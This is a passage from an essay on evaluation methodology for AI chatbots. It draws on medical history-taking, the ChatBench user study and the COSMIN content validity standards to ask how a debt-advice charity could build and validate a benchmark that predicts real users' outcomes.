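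*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* argues that most tests begin after someone has already turned the patient's problem into a clear question. Doctors arrive at that question by taking a history. In a study the paper cites, the diagnosis based on only the referral letter and the history matched the final one for 66 of 80 new patients. The paper's four test cases, written by physicians, open with incomplete, misspelled messages that sound harmless, and the danger becomes clear only in later turns. They test whether a model asks the key questions first and corrects an unsafe plan. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) also takes into account that the advice people get depends on what they ask.

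An experiment that kept the test questions the same suggests that more realistic questions would not close the gap. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) used 396 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of knowledge. Participants chatted with either GPT-4o or a much weaker model, Llama-3.1-8b, before answering, and earned a small bonus for each correct answer.

When the model answered the test with a single letter, as is usual, its accuracy differed from that of people using it by 21 percentage points on average. The difference fell to 10 points when the model answered in its own words. GPT-4o's lead over Llama was 25 points when the models worked alone, 9 when people used them, and 5 when people had first tried the question by themselves. Users often phrased the question less clearly than the test did, but they also caught some of the models' mistakes, and Llama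 made more mistakes than GPT-4o.

Both models are old, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones. The finding is still a problem for the charity, because people might do about equally well with two chatbots that score 10 points apart on the debt benchmark.

A test's format can affect its results even when no person takes part. One study reported that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) reran that study's 60 cases on six leading models in four formats, including the original structured prompt and a version in a patient's own words, with the same information in each. It concludes that format influences the measured failures, but that natural wording does not simply make the models safe.

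A defender of content validity would be partly right to reply that the tests in these studies had poor content, since real users leave things out and a good benchmark would include that. The debt team's interviews showed that people write "im behind on everything" and shut the laptop when the answer is too long. Test cases based on this behavior would probably predict results better than tidy exam questions, but the team can't know how much better until it gives people the chatbots and records what they do.

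The debt team may not have to repeat that study for every new model. Chang and colleagues trained a language model on part of their data to imitate users. The training raised the correlation between simulated results and those of real people by more than 20 points on questions the model hadn't seen. The debt team could screen new versions with such a simulator and bring people back when the simulated results changed sharply.

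### Doubts from within medicine

Medical researchers have reason to ask whether elaborate work on content produces better measures. COSMIN's criteria rest on expert agreement and on the good argument that a score is hard to interpret if nobody has shown what it covers. Chambers and colleagues warn that poor content can lead researchers to misread trials and waste resources, but they do not directly compare measures built with and without elaborate work on content.

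Testing whether patient interviews improve a questionnaire would require two questionnaires for the same condition, one based on months of interviews and the other written by a few specialists in an afternoon. Researchers could then test which better detects the effect of a treatment known to work. The quick one might do nearly as well, because specialists have listened to many patients. AI developers who have never met anyone in serious debt would have less reason to expect a benchmark they wrote quickly for such people to do as well.

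The evidence is clearer that reviewers struggle to apply the standards. *Methodological quality of 100 recent systematic reviews of health-related outcome measurement instruments* found that about two-thirds of the reviews claimed to evaluate content validity. Only 25 reported using COSMIN's guideline for it, and only 13 of those appear to have used it correctly. Reviewers often skipped judging the questionnaire's content themselves. Mokkink and colleagues acknowledge that such reviews are challenging and need to improve. Chambers and colleagues say that some reviewers leave out content validity because evaluating it takes too long.

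A rating can also depend on how well researchers describe their work. In one of Chambers and colleagues' examples, researchers held 20 in-depth interviews with wheelchair users who had spinal cord injuries. The recommended rating is still "doubtful", because the article doesn't say how skilled the interviewers were or whether they used a topic guide. If AI developers adopted the same checklist, a team that interviewed people well could get a poor rating for leaving out such details, and a team could raise its rating by learning what to report without improving its interviews.

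None of this shows that the standards require the wrong things. Chambers and colleagues suggest making the work manageable by reviewing content validity separately and dropping questionnaires that clearly fail before examining anything else. They also don't think every question requires patient involvement. They involved no patients in their own study because they judged that doing so was unlikely to add much to guidance on applying COSMIN's rules.

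The debt team could test whether its interviews made its rubric better at predicting what people do about their debts. It still has the original rubric, which it wrote without asking anyone in debt. It could have several hundred people use the chatbots, score every conversation with both rubrics, and ask each person two weeks later what they had done about their debts. With averages for only ten chatbots, a correlation of 0.6 between scores and results would have a 95% confidence interval of about −0.05 to 0.89, so the team should compare individual conversations instead. If the original rubric predicted people's actions equally well, the interviews would not have improved the predictions, but the team would still need them to know whether those actions were what mattered most to people in debt.
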